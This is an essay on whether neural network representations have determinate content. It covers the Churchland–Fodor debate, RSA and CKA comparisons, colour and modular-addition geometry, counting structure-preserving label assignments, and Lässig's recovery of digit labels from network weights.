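Philosophers had much the same argument in the 1990s. Paul Churchland held that a concept is a region in a space with many dimensions, and that two people or two networks have similar concepts if their regions are arranged similarly. In one of Churchland's examples, the space contains faces and its dimensions are properties that make faces look alike, such as nose width.

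Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that the positions mean nothing until something determines what the dimensions stand for. If one of them stood for the weight of the face's owner instead of the width of the nose, neighbouring faces would no longer look alike. A dimension can't get its content from its place in a further space, because the same question would arise about that space's dimensions. Churchland seemed to accept that causal relations to the world fix what the dimensions stand for. But if a dimension for redness gets its content from red things, they asked, why shouldn't the concept of a dog get its content from dogs, without any space?

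Fodor and Lepore also asked how to compare spaces with different dimensions. Suppose you locate Nebraska partly by its distance from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Churchland's theory then needs a rule for measuring how similar our concepts of Nebraska are, and Fodor and Lepore could not find one.

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed comparing two networks of different sizes by giving them the same inputs, measuring the distances between activations within each network, and correlating the two sets of distances. This method is essentially RSA. Networks trained on the same categorisation task were similar on this measure, even when they had different numbers of hidden neurons and their inputs were encoded differently. Churchland called the result a decisive answer to the challenge.

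Fodor and Lepore didn't think that showing two networks have similar patterns of activation was enough to show that the patterns have similar contents, and they wanted an argument for that further step. The dimensions of an activation space are neurons, whereas those of Churchland's space of faces are properties of faces.

I think each side had a point about a different freedom. Laakso and Cottrell showed how to compare vehicles between networks whose neurons differ in number and numbering, without interpreting any individual neuron. If content depends only on relative position, it needs no labelled axes, and part of the original objection no longer applies. But the thermometer and light-sensor networks described earlier have identical distances between their states whenever they receive the same numbers, even though one responds to heat and the other to light. Distances alone can't account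 for that difference. This limitation was easy to overlook in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments because they gave both networks the same task and paired their states by input.

In neuroscience, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly argue that researchers may have reached contradictory conclusions about whether deep networks resemble primate vision because they wrongly inferred how the systems work from RSA scores.

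### Word use as a rival target

A language model's states for colour words could represent either the colours or the statistics of the words. People write about similar colours in similar ways, so these statistics reflect how similar the colours are. Williams points out that the model's states might match colour space only because they match the statistics.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how word statistics can produce such shapes. They study simple models that have no information about light and learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. Training adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors approximates the words' association, which is roughly the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Suppose the associations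 of "red" with "red", "yellow", "green" and "blue" are 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the other three words follow the same pattern round the colour wheel. Subtracting the average, which is 1, leaves 1, 0, −1 and 0. These are the dot products of (1, 0) with (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the four words lie evenly spaced on a circle.

Karkada and colleagues mention the colour wheel as one case of their theory, but they mainly test it on months, years and places. The months formed a circle in both simple word vectors and a large language model. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that named two or more months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. Words such as "grass" and "blood" might similarly preserve a circle of colours.

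The colour studies give some evidence that activations reflect how colour words are used, even where that use departs from colour. Abdou and colleagues found a poorer match for names that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", where the word isn't an ordinary description of colour. Names that appear in more varied grammatical settings matched better. The good results for fastText and layer 0 also support this.

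All this supports the view that the models' colour geometry comes from word use. It doesn't follow that the geometry represents word use. A weather map drawn from weather station reports shows the weather, even though the person who drew it saw only the reports. Colours affected what people wrote, and that writing affected the model, so colours and writing are both causes of the activations.

More careful statistics would help to separate the two. *Beyond Color Geometry (2026)* tests whether image models match human colour categories after removing the agreement that colour distance explains. One could similarly remove the part of a language model's geometry that word statistics explain, and check whether the rest still matches CIELAB. If it did, word use could not fully explain the match. But even that result would not be evidence that the model uses the resemblance.

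### Two questions about use

Williams, drawing on Shea, divides the question of whether a system exploits a resemblance into two. One is whether the system's processing is sensitive to the relations among its states. Shea imagines a brain whose neurons differ slightly in colour, in a way that happens to mirror something in the environment. The colours would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

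Similarly, a network might not use the distances between activations. Suppose later layers use only the second coordinate of the activations for our three colour words. Moving "blue" from (3, 0) to (6, 0) would change its distance from both other words, and therefore the CKA score, but nothing else in the network would change. To show that a model uses the distances, one has to change them without compensating elsewhere in the network and look for an effect.

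Williams's example of such evidence comes from experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on capital cities. Adding one vector made a model answer "Warsaw" instead of "Poland", and the same vector turned "China" into "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases. Even where it worked, it showed only that the model uses a fixed offset between countries and capitals, which a model could do without using distances. Each kind of relation needs its own test, so the result on capitals is little evidence of whether models use the distances between colour words.

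This question is about the vehicle, and the answer is the same for every rotated copy of the model. If the answer is yes, we learn which relations among the states the network uses, but not whether those relations represent colours or word use.

The second question, which addresses target indeterminacy, is whether the system succeeds at its task because its states match a particular target. For example, the distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids. Even if the brain used the distances between its states, their match with the asteroids would not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

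According to Williams, what counts as success for a language model depends on what its training reinforced. Training on next-token prediction rewards whatever people are likely to write, and fine-tuning on human ratings can also reward answers for being true. When asked for the colour of white wine, a model trained only on next-token prediction succeeds if it gives the most likely continuation, which may well be "white", whereas a model also fine-tuned to give true answers does better to answer "pale yellow".

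Williams proposes testing which match explains success by adjusting the geometry of a layer towards each candidate in turn. For colours, one would move the states closer to the pattern of CIELAB in one test and closer to the pattern of word use in another, then compare the effects on performance. The tests need words for which the two patterns differ. "Black" and "white" might be suitable, since they are at opposite ends of the lightness axis but often occur together in text.

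Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test with places. When they pushed a model's state for a city away from the city's true coordinates, the model got worse at naming the country. Pushing the state towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that they didn't try the rival pattern, in which cities are close if people mention them together. They also marked the model's answers for truth, although the models had only learned to predict text.

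Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does not accept success as the test. Yetman describes someone who reliably gets lost because the compass rose on their map of Toronto points the wrong way. It is still a map of Toronto, so Yetman requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour of the relevant kind, successful or not. This is a good objection to judging a representation by whether the behaviour currently succeeds. It has less force against Williams, who looks at what stabilised the behaviour during training, because a structure that helped then can be misused now.

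Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) argue in *Meaning from matching* that a system that represents something must also be able to evaluate its information, for instance by checking one source against another, which is more than Williams requires. A typewriter responds to every keystroke but can't detect that a sentence is false. They hold that RSA can reveal correspondences but can't fully characterise the mechanisms that use them. A colour model would come closer to meeting their condition if it used its colour geometry to reject a description such as "a pale, almost black yellow".

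Fine-tuning could change the answer to Williams's second question even if it left the activations for colour words unchanged. The model would then get the same score on every measure in the table before and after fine-tuning. But matching how people write might explain its success before fine-tuning, while matching the colours might explain its success afterwards.

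## A network that adds on a circle

The range of colours is asymmetric enough to rule out most ways of reshuffling it, but remainders are far more regular. To add modulo p, we add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Hours on a clock face work the same way with p = 12. Researchers understand small networks trained on this task unusually well, and we can count exactly how many assignments are consistent with the structure.

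### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those pairs but began to get the rest right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. They then worked out from the weights how the network adds.

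The network's embedding places each number a at the point

(cos 2πka/p, sin 2πka/p)

on a circle. The whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers lie round the circle in their usual order, and at frequency 2 each number is two places further on than the one before. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that all p numbers get different points if k and p have no common factor. When p is prime, this holds for every k from 1 to p − 1.

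Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. Take p = 7 and k = 1. The number 3 is three sevenths of a turn from 0, and 5 is five sevenths. Together they make eight sevenths, which ends at the same point as one seventh, the position of 1. The network gives each possible answer c a score of about

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. The neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, still score 0.62. A second circle at frequency 2 gives those two answers −0.22. If we add the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and no other gets more than 0.40.

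Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing them from the output left the network no better than chance, while removing all the others reduced its error. Four more runs, which differed only in their random seed, used three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

### Later explanations and corrections

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why the frequencies vary. They trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, counting k and 23 − k as one because they give mirror-image circles. The researchers also proved, for a simplified network, that the frequency with the strongest and best-aligned starting weights in each neuron comes to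 dominate the others. The frequency a neuron learns therefore depends on its random starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports an even spread of frequencies for addition modulo 15, which suggests that training doesn't favour any particular frequency.

However, training a lone neuron on the task doesn't force it into a single frequency, as Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*. The number of frequencies in the whole network depends on its design. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, this number grows only with the logarithm of p if the network has trained embeddings or more than one hidden layer. That would explain why Nanda and colleagues found a handful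 of frequencies while He and colleagues found all of them.

The most important correction is that the sum gets its own circle later in the network than Nanda and colleagues thought. They believed that the attention and hidden layers multiply sines and cosines to place it there. Zhong and colleagues later called this method a "clock" and described a rival, the "pizza", which adds the two points as vectors. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of networks trained to add modulo 59. In the first hidden layer they found the filled disc that this vector addition produces, even in networks that were supposed to be clocks. One design, which keeps the two embeddings separate, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead. A circle for the sum appeared only in later layers or in the output scores.

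Adding vectors is enough because of what the neurons do next. With w = 2πk/p, a typical neuron in the first hidden layer receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ),

where the phase φ is an angle that differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose the neuron squares this, as in He and colleagues' simplified network. The square contains the term

2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b)),

and the first part of it depends only on the sum a + b. He and colleagues found that each neuron's outgoing weights have a phase of 2φ, which picks out this part. When the network adds up many neurons with different phases, much of the rest cancels.

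### Turning the circle by one step

Suppose a network adds modulo 7 with a single circle at frequency 1. Rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn moves each number to where the next one was, so 3 moves to where 4 was, and 6 to where 0 was. If we also adjust the weights that read the embeddings, as we do when rotating the residual stream, the two changes cancel and every answer stays the same, even though the point that used to stand for 4 now stands for 3.

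If we turn the embeddings and leave the other weights alone, the later layers receive the states for 4 and 6 when the inputs are 3 and 5. They add these correctly, and since 4 + 6 = 10, the network outputs 3 instead of 1. The change raises every answer by 2. (In a network with several circles, the circle at frequency k has to turn by k sevenths to have the same effect.) This regular pattern of errors would be good evidence that the later layers use the positions on the circle.

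We can also keep the network the same and change only what we take its states to stand for. Suppose we read every state as one more than before. The network still turns the states for 3 and 5 into the state for 1, but we would now describe this as 4 + 6 = 2, which is false modulo 7. If we instead double every number modulo 7, the same calculation becomes 6 + 3 = 2, which is true, and all the other sums stay true as well. The network's additions therefore fit at least two assignments of numbers to states equally well.

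### Counting the assignments

A short lemma lets us count all the assignments of numbers to states that preserve addition. Let α and β be two such assignments, and define s(x) = β(α⁻¹(x)). To find s(x), we take the state that stands for x under α and look up the number it stands for under β.

Since α and β are one-to-one, s is too. Suppose x + y = z. Because α preserves addition, the network combines the states α⁻¹(x) and α⁻¹(y) into α⁻¹(z). β assigns these three states the numbers s(x), s(y) and s(z), and it also preserves addition, so s(x) + s(y) = s(z). So s is an automorphism of the numbers, and β is α followed by s. The same proof works for any other relation. Conversely, α followed by any automorphism is also a structure-preserving assignment. Therefore, if at least one such assignment exists, there are exactly as many as the target has automorphisms.

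For addition modulo 7, an automorphism s must send 0 to 0, since 0 is the only number that gives itself when added to itself. It must send 2 = 1 + 1 to s(1) + s(1), 3 to three times s(1), and so on, so the choice of s(1) determines the rest. Because 7 is prime, the multiples of any number from 1 to 6 reach all seven values before repeating, so s(1) can be any of these six numbers, and there are six automorphisms.

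If an assignment only has to preserve neighbourhood, so that neighbouring states stand for consecutive numbers, 0 can go in any of seven places. Then 1 can go on either side of it, and the rest must follow in order, which makes 14 assignments. If an assignment has to preserve both addition and neighbourhood, 0 must stay where it is, and 1 must either stay in its own place or take the place of 6. This leaves two assignments, the original and its mirror image.

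| What an assignment must preserve | Changes allowed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Multiply every number by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 6 |
| Neighbourhood on the circle | Shift all the numbers, with or without reversing their order | 14 |
| Both | Keep every number, or replace each by its negative | 2 |
| Addition, and the input and output tokens | None | 1 |

The network produces a particular state when it receives the token "3". In the last row, we require that state to stand for 3, and do the same for every other input and output, which leaves only one assignment. When addition has to be preserved, fixing one token other than "0" is enough, because it determines s(1). Preserving only neighbourhood requires fixing two tokens, because one would still allow a reflection.

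Adjacency is also an unreliable guide to which number each state represents. At frequency 2, the numbers go round the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. If we assumed that adjacent states stand for consecutive numbers, there would be 14 possible assignments, and all of them would conflict with the tokens. The correct assignment is one of the six that preserve addition.

So a symmetry of what a network represents can produce real target indeterminacy. If addition is the only fact we consider, six assignments fit the same weights and states equally well. Choosing a standard orientation for every such circle would remove the freedom to rotate it, but all six assignments would remain. Taking the tokens into account leaves a single assignment, though we can still rotate the circle and adjust the weights to match.

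A network can also add on a circle to compute something other than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 by placing the numbers on circles and adding angles. This works because, modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of a single number, and multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents. For example, modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. If we put these six numbers around a circle in that order and label their places 0 to 5, adding places 1 and 2 gives place 3. We can read this as adding the places, 1 + 2 = 3 modulo 6, or as multiplying the numbers in those places, 3 × 2 = 6 modulo 7.

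### The same numbers with a similarity of zero

Suppose two networks add modulo 7, one with its circle at frequency 1 and the other at frequency 2. In both, the state that the token "3" produces stands for 3. But linear CKA, the similarity measure from the colour studies, gives their embeddings a score of exactly 0.

The dot product of the states for i and j is cos(2πd/7) in the first network and cos(4πd/7) in the second, where d = i − j. Both sets of states already average zero. The numerator of CKA adds up the products of these two cosines over all pairs, and each value of d modulo 7 occurs equally often. The product is 1 for d = 0, −0.1387 for d = ±1, 0.2005 for d = ±2 and −0.5617 for d = ±3. Counting the last three twice each, we get

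1 − 0.2775 + 0.4010 − 1.1235 = 0.

The products sum to exactly zero because each one equals half of cos(2πd/7) + cos(6πd/7), and both cosines add up to zero over the seven values of d. The formula for CKA in *FlowGenesis* (2026) has an equivalent numerator, the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, and here all four entries are zero. CCA therefore also gives zero, even though it is invariant to every invertible linear map.

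CKA is 0 because we paired the two networks' states for the same number. The second network, at frequency 2, places a where the first, at frequency 1, places 2a. If we instead pair the second network's state for a with the first network's state for 2a, the two arrangements coincide and CKA rises to 1. Doubling is one of the six automorphisms. McCracken and colleagues use such relabellings to bring neurons with any frequency to frequency 1 so that they can compare them.

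Changing the frequency isn't strictly a parameter symmetry, because it alters some of the output. Both networks give 1 as their top answer to 3 + 5, but the next-highest answers are 0 and 2 in the first network and 4 and 5 in the second.

Networks with several circles can also get very low scores, even when they add the same 113 numbers. Suppose the embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' networks consisted only of equal-sized circles at the frequencies they use. CKA would then equal the number of shared frequencies divided by the square root of the product of the two networks' frequency counts. The main network shares no frequency with the one that uses 2, 9, 19 and 31, so their score would be 0. Another network uses 17, 32, 42 and 51, one of which is among the main network's five, so that pair would score 1/√20, or about 0.22. Relabelling couldn't make either pair coincide, because it multiplies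 all the frequencies by the same number and can't turn five circles into four.

### Celsius and Fahrenheit

One can accept that there are six assignments but deny that this matters. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that different schemes for saying what a speaker's words refer to can be equally good, and compared choosing among them to choosing a temperature scale. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, defends the comparison. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but we still think there is a fact about how cold it is. In another of Davidson's examples, if 1, 2 and 3 capture how somebody values three options, so do −17, −2 and 13, because the steps between them are also equal. Indeterminacy of this kind shows only that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant".

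Structuralism about mathematics, the view that numbers are only positions in a structure, gives a reason to apply this to remainders. If the structure is addition modulo 7, nothing in it distinguishes 1 from 2. Adding either one repeatedly produces all seven numbers, and any statement about 1 that mentions only addition is also true of 2. On this view, asking whether a state stands for 1 or 2 is like asking whether the temperature is 0 or 32 without naming a scale, and choosing one of the six assignments is like choosing the scale.

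This reply is convincing for bare remainders, but it makes very little of the content a matter of notation. Of the 5,040 ways to pair seven states with seven numbers, all but six get some sums wrong. The reply also depends on leaving out multiplication. Multiplication distinguishes 1 from 2, since 1 × 1 = 1 but 2 × 2 = 4, and only one assignment preserves both operations.

Davidson applied the idea far more widely. As Jackman describes the principle, if one assignment of things to words makes the right sentences true, so do endlessly many others, because we can swap the things that names refer to and reinterpret every other word to match. For the remainders, we would have to reinterpret "plus" to match the swapped numbers, and then all 5,040 pairings would work. Newman's made-up relations had the same effect. Davidson concluded that we have no grounds for taking "Londres" to refer to London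 rather than Sydney.

The temperature analogy fits this case poorly, because zero degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, whereas London and Sydney are different cities. Davidson's answer, quoted in *Davidson on reference* by J. Robert G. Williams (2012, not the Williams who writes about language models), is that reference is only "a theoretical construct" for working out when whole sentences are true, so a scheme that gets the sentences right is adequate. But in *Permutations and Foster Problems*, the same Williams argues that it is far from clear that the swapping argument works within Davidson's own theory of meaning. In any case, the analogy makes the choice harmless only if there is nothing more to the target than the relations that the rival assignments preserve.

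### Days of the week

The days of the week also form a cycle of seven. We can't add Monday to Thursday, and no day has a special role like that of 0, but we can say which day comes three days after Monday. An automorphism that preserves "three days after" can only shift every day by the same amount, so seven assignments preserve the structure.

These seven differ in more than notation, because "Monday" refers to actual days as well as to a position in a cycle. Someone who takes a model's "Monday" to mean Tuesday will arrive a day late for a Monday meeting. How people use the word determines which day it stands for, and fixing one day fixes the other six.

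A language model may also use more structure than the cycle contains. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the weekdays in a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it works out the day three days after Friday by counting Monday as 1, adding in ordinary base 10 and converting the total back into a day, rather than by moving round the circle. The model did much better when the total was at most 7 (95.2% correct) than when it was higher (64.9%). They take this as a sign that the first day is privileged in some sense.

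Months give clearer evidence than weekdays. Accuracy on months fell from 100% to 68.1% when the answer went past December once. On weekdays, the model still got 87.8% right when the total was between 8 and 14, but only 25.0% when it was higher. Most of the weekday drop comes from questions that go past the end of the week twice, and these also involve the longest intervals.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues took part of the model's state from questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases the model then gave the predicted total, which is 14 in this example (8 for August plus 6), or that total plus 100. Totals of 9 and 21 produced different outputs, although both correspond to September and would share a position on a cycle of twelve. The only automorphism of ordinary addition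 on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on is the one that changes nothing, so this part of the model's processing allows none of the relabelings that the circle alone would.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the points between the days on Llama's circle represent anything. If they represented times of day, a small turn from Wednesday towards Thursday should mean a later hour on Wednesday. Mentioning a clock time moved the state round the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated additions such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When the researchers moved the state halfway towards the next day, the hour the model predicted hardly changed. A change of the same size in a direction off the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

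The weekday circle thus behaves like seven separate states, and we can ignore turns of less than a whole day when counting assignments. Because the gaps between the states are uneven, we can identify each state without its label. But the gaps would help determine which day a state stands for only if the days themselves differed in a matching way and the model used that match.

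## Recovering scrambled digit labels from a network's weights

The remainders after division by 7 are so regular that six ways of labeling them preserve all their sums. Handwritten digits are less regular, since a 4 looks much more like a 9 than like a 0. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tested whether this irregularity is enough to work out which digit each output neuron stands for when the order of the neurons is unknown. For networks trained in one particular way, the digits could be worked out every time.

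The question comes from the philosophy of consciousness. One program can decode a string of bits as a picture while another decodes it as music, so the bits alone don't determine what they encode. Lässig argues that experience is different, because the brain state of someone who sees a red square couldn't equally well be an experience of a green triangle. If experience depends only on what happens inside the brain, something in the brain must determine what is experienced, and Lässig proposes that it is the relations among neurons. The networks are a simple test of this idea, and Lässig doesn't suggest that they are conscious.

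### Matching the output neurons

The networks had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and ten outputs. They were fully connected, so every neuron received input from every neuron in the previous layer. Lässig trained two groups of networks with Adam on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for two passes through the data. One group was trained with dropout, which switched off a random 20% of the hidden neurons at each step, and the other without it. A third group was left untrained. Each group had 1,000 networks with different random seeds.

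Each output neuron has a list of 50 incoming weights. Lässig shuffled a network's ten output neurons and calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of lists, which gives a 10 × 10 table of similarities. Renumbering the hidden neurons reorders all ten lists in the same way, so it doesn't affect the table.

To identify the neurons, Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose output labels were known, and used the result as a reference. If G is the reference table and T is the table of an unlabelled network, the task is to find the ordering σ that minimises

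Σ (G_ij − T_σ(i)σ(j))²

over all pairs i and j. Lässig tried all 10! orderings for each of ten test networks.

In a made-up example with three digits, the reference similarities are 0.4 for 3 and 8, 0.1 for 3 and 1, and −0.2 for 8 and 1. An unlabelled network has neurons A, B and C, with similarities of 0.5 for A and C, 0.1 for B and C, and −0.1 for A and B. The best match assigns 8 to A, 1 to B and 3 to C, which gives a sum of squared differences of 0.02, counting each pair once. Swapping 3 and 8 raises the sum to 0.14, and the other four assignments raise it further.

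Lässig also trained a small transformer on 800 networks with known labels to predict a neuron's digit from the table, then tested it on 200 other networks. A similar decoder estimated the position of input neurons.

| Training | Digit, by matching | Digit, by trained decoder | Input position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | 75% | 0.695 |
| Without dropout | 38% | 25% | 0.844 |
| None | 12% | 10% | −0.008 |

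Guessing would get 10% of the digits right. The perfect score comes from only ten networks, and a method that failed on a quarter of networks would still succeed on all ten about 6% of the time. But matching also worked well when the reference and the test network had hidden layers of different sizes, so the result probably isn't due to chance.

With only two output neurons, matching did no better than chance, because the table then contains a single similarity, which is the same in either order. This is an instance of the lemma about automorphisms from the previous section. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove that no amount of data or computing power can resolve this kind of ambiguity when matching two tables. In their simulation of a ring of nine evenly spaced hues, giving the search 64 times as many starting points hardly improved the matches. Across 93 sets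 of activations from image models, replacing nine evenly spaced hues with nine less regular colours cut the share of badly wrong matches from 75% to 2%.

Lässig tried every ordering, so a poor search can't explain the low score for networks trained without dropout. In those networks, the correct ordering was at best slightly better than many wrong ones. Lässig suggests that dropout forces similar digits to share hidden neurons, which makes the pattern of similarities more distinctive, but did not test this.

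Longer training might remove the pattern. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) presents evidence that, late in training, the weight lists of the classes approach equal lengths, with equal angles between them. With ten classes, every cosine would then be −1/9 and all 3.6 million orderings would fit equally well. Real networks only approach this limit, so small differences may remain. Still, matching may have worked partly because Lässig's networks were trained briefly.

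### What the ambiguity score measures

Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation R as the conditional entropy of its interpretation I:

H(I|R) = −Σ_r p(r) Σ_i p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r).

This is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the interpretation I once we know the representation R. It is 0 if R always determines I, and about 3.3 if all ten digits remain equally likely.

As Lässig acknowledges, the experiments estimate a different quantity, H(I|R,C). The context C includes the dataset, the architecture and what is being decoded. We already know that the network classifies handwritten digits and that each output neuron stands for one of them, so we only have to match neurons to digits. If matching always succeeds, H(I|R,C) is 0. An accuracy of 38% guarantees only that it is at most 2.9 bits.

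H(I|R) is at least as large as H(I|R,C), because extra information can't raise the average uncertainty. The difference between them is the information about the interpretation that the context adds to the representation. A perfect matching score doesn't limit this difference, so H(I|R) may be much larger.

The experiment shows that the similarities among the ten neurons are irregular enough, and consistent enough between networks, to recover the neurons' order after a shuffle. Lässig concludes that relational structure "completely determines what each neuron represents", but the names of the digits come from the five reference networks. If Lässig had labelled the reference neurons with ten kinds of clothing, the same search would have found the same ordering and given the neurons clothing labels.

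A low score doesn't show that a network's content is ambiguous either. Matching would also fail if a network's table had no symmetry but happened to differ from the reference. The networks trained without dropout classified digits almost as well as the others, so it would be strange to say that most of their output neurons lack definite contents.

If the hidden neurons use ReLU, rescaling one of them can also make matching mostly fail without changing the function the network computes. Dividing its incoming weights by a million and multiplying its outgoing weights by a million makes it dominate all ten lists, so every cosine comes close to 1 or −1.

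### Shuffling the pixels

A thought experiment shows why matching can't establish that the neurons represent digits. Suppose the same random reordering of the 784 pixels is applied to every training and test image. Each image becomes a scatter of grey dots but keeps its label. Networks like Lässig's would learn to classify these images just as well, and their output weights would follow the same statistical distribution as before.

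To see why, let Q be the permutation matrix that turns an image x into the shuffled image Qx. Take an untrained network with first-layer weights W₁. Make a second network with first-layer weights W₁Qᵀ and copy all the other weights unchanged. Show x to the first network and Qx to the second. Since

W₁QᵀQx = W₁x,

the hidden neurons receive the same values in both networks, and both make the same error.

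The networks also learn in the same way. For one image, the gradient for the first-layer weights is δxᵀ, where δ lists how strongly the error depends on the input to each hidden neuron. In the second network it is δ(Qx)ᵀ = (δxᵀ)Qᵀ, which is the same matrix with its columns reordered. The gradients for all later layers are identical. Adam treats each weight separately, so every weight changes by the same amount as its counterpart. After one step, the first-layer weights still differ only by Qᵀ and all the other weights are still equal. The same holds after every later step, as long as both networks see the images in the same order and dropout switches off the same hidden neurons, so the two networks finish training with identical output weights.

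Researchers usually draw all the weights in the first layer independently from the same distribution, which makes W₁Qᵀ exactly as likely as W₁. Networks trained on shuffled images would therefore have the same distribution of output weights as networks trained on ordinary ones, even though nobody would choose one network's initial weights to match another's.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* They wanted to explain why convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, need fewer examples. A fully connected network learns equally well if the pixels are shuffled in the same way in every image, so it can't benefit from their original arrangement. If it is trained with plain gradient descent from initial weights drawn from a bell curve, it also learns equally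 well when every input vector is rotated in the same way.

Lässig's method uses only the output weights, so it would label the shuffled networks as accurately as the originals. In a shuffled network, the neuron it labelled "3" would respond to a certain kind of scattered pixel pattern and would generally fail to recognise an ordinary 3. The shuffled and original networks compute different functions, so shuffling the pixels isn't a parameter symmetry.

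What this neuron represents depends on where the shuffling happens. If a camera with crossed wires photographs real digits, the neuron still responds to handwritten 3s, and the label is right. Now suppose a factory makes ten kinds of speckled card that happen to produce the same pixel values in a normal camera. No digits are involved, and the neuron responds to one kind of speckle. The weights and inputs can be the same in both cases. This is target indeterminacy, as with the thermometers and light sensors, and it remains even though the table of similarities has no symmetry.

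Suppose that half of all networks are trained on ordinary images and half on speckled cards with the pixels in one fixed shuffled order. The output weights don't indicate which half a network belongs to. Even if matching always succeeds within each half, so that H(I|R,C) is 0, H(I|R) is still one bit.

This example wouldn't work for a convolutional network, because shuffling separates the neighbouring pixels that its filters combine. A milder change, such as mirroring every image, would work if the architecture treats left and right alike, because a network with mirrored filters would then learn in the same way.

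### Where the position decoder would put the pixels

Lässig's other experiment tested whether the first-layer weights reveal where in the image each input neuron's pixel lies. The decoder received the cosines between the input neurons' lists of outgoing weights, in random order, and estimated a pixel's distance from the centre of the image. Unlike with the output neurons, it did better on networks trained without dropout, where it explained 84% of the variation in distance, but Lässig does not settle why.

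For a network trained on shuffled images, this decoder would recover each pixel's position before the shuffle. This is because the first-layer weights are those of an ordinary network with the columns reordered, and the decoder ignores column order. Its estimates would still explain 84% of the variation in the original positions, but they would be unrelated to the pixels' positions in the shuffled images the network received. If the estimates varied as much as before, R² for the shuffled positions would be about −0.84, far worse than guessing the average every time.

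The original layout is recoverable because nearby pixels in ordinary images tend to have similar brightness, and shuffling doesn't change which pixels vary together. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues used these correlations in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* to reconstruct images whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same unknown way. With 2,000 photographs of objects, they placed pixels with a typical error of slightly more than one pixel. Price, Kott and colleagues did something similar with colour photographs in *Self-Organizing Maps for the Reconstruction of Images in Pixel Permuted Image Stacks* (2026). So the weights contain information about which pixels vary together. Those pixels are usually near each other in the image, but they need not be.

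Le Roux and colleagues could recover the layout only up to rotation, mirroring and scale. Rotation and mirroring weren't a problem for Lässig's decoder, because they leave every pixel's distance from the centre unchanged. A decoder trained on labelled networks might also distinguish left from right, since digits are lopsided, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Lässig's replies

Lässig anticipates the objection that the decoder supplies the meaning, and replies that decoders "discover structure rather than impose it", because the same pattern appears in many networks and even across architectures. The decoders do discover the pattern, since they would have done as well on untrained networks if they had invented it. But the decoder would find the same pattern in a network trained on speckled cards, so finding it doesn't settle what the pattern stands for.

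Lässig also argues that the dependence on context is a practical limitation. A decoder given a network's output weights could tell whether the network had learned MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing images) with 99.8% accuracy for networks trained with dropout and 84.3% for those trained without it. Lässig therefore expects that a universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, could infer the context from a network's structure and so come close to measuring H(I|R).

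The dataset test has only two options, and the decoder had seen labelled examples of both. A universal decoder would have many more options, but training could not help it distinguish ordinary from shuffled images, because the output weights have the same distribution in both cases. If only one network in a thousand had learned from shuffled images, a decoder could still be right nearly every time by always answering "ordinary". The remaining uncertainty would be about 0.01 bits, compared with one bit if both kinds of network were equally common. This accuracy would come from how people usually train networks rather than from the network itself.

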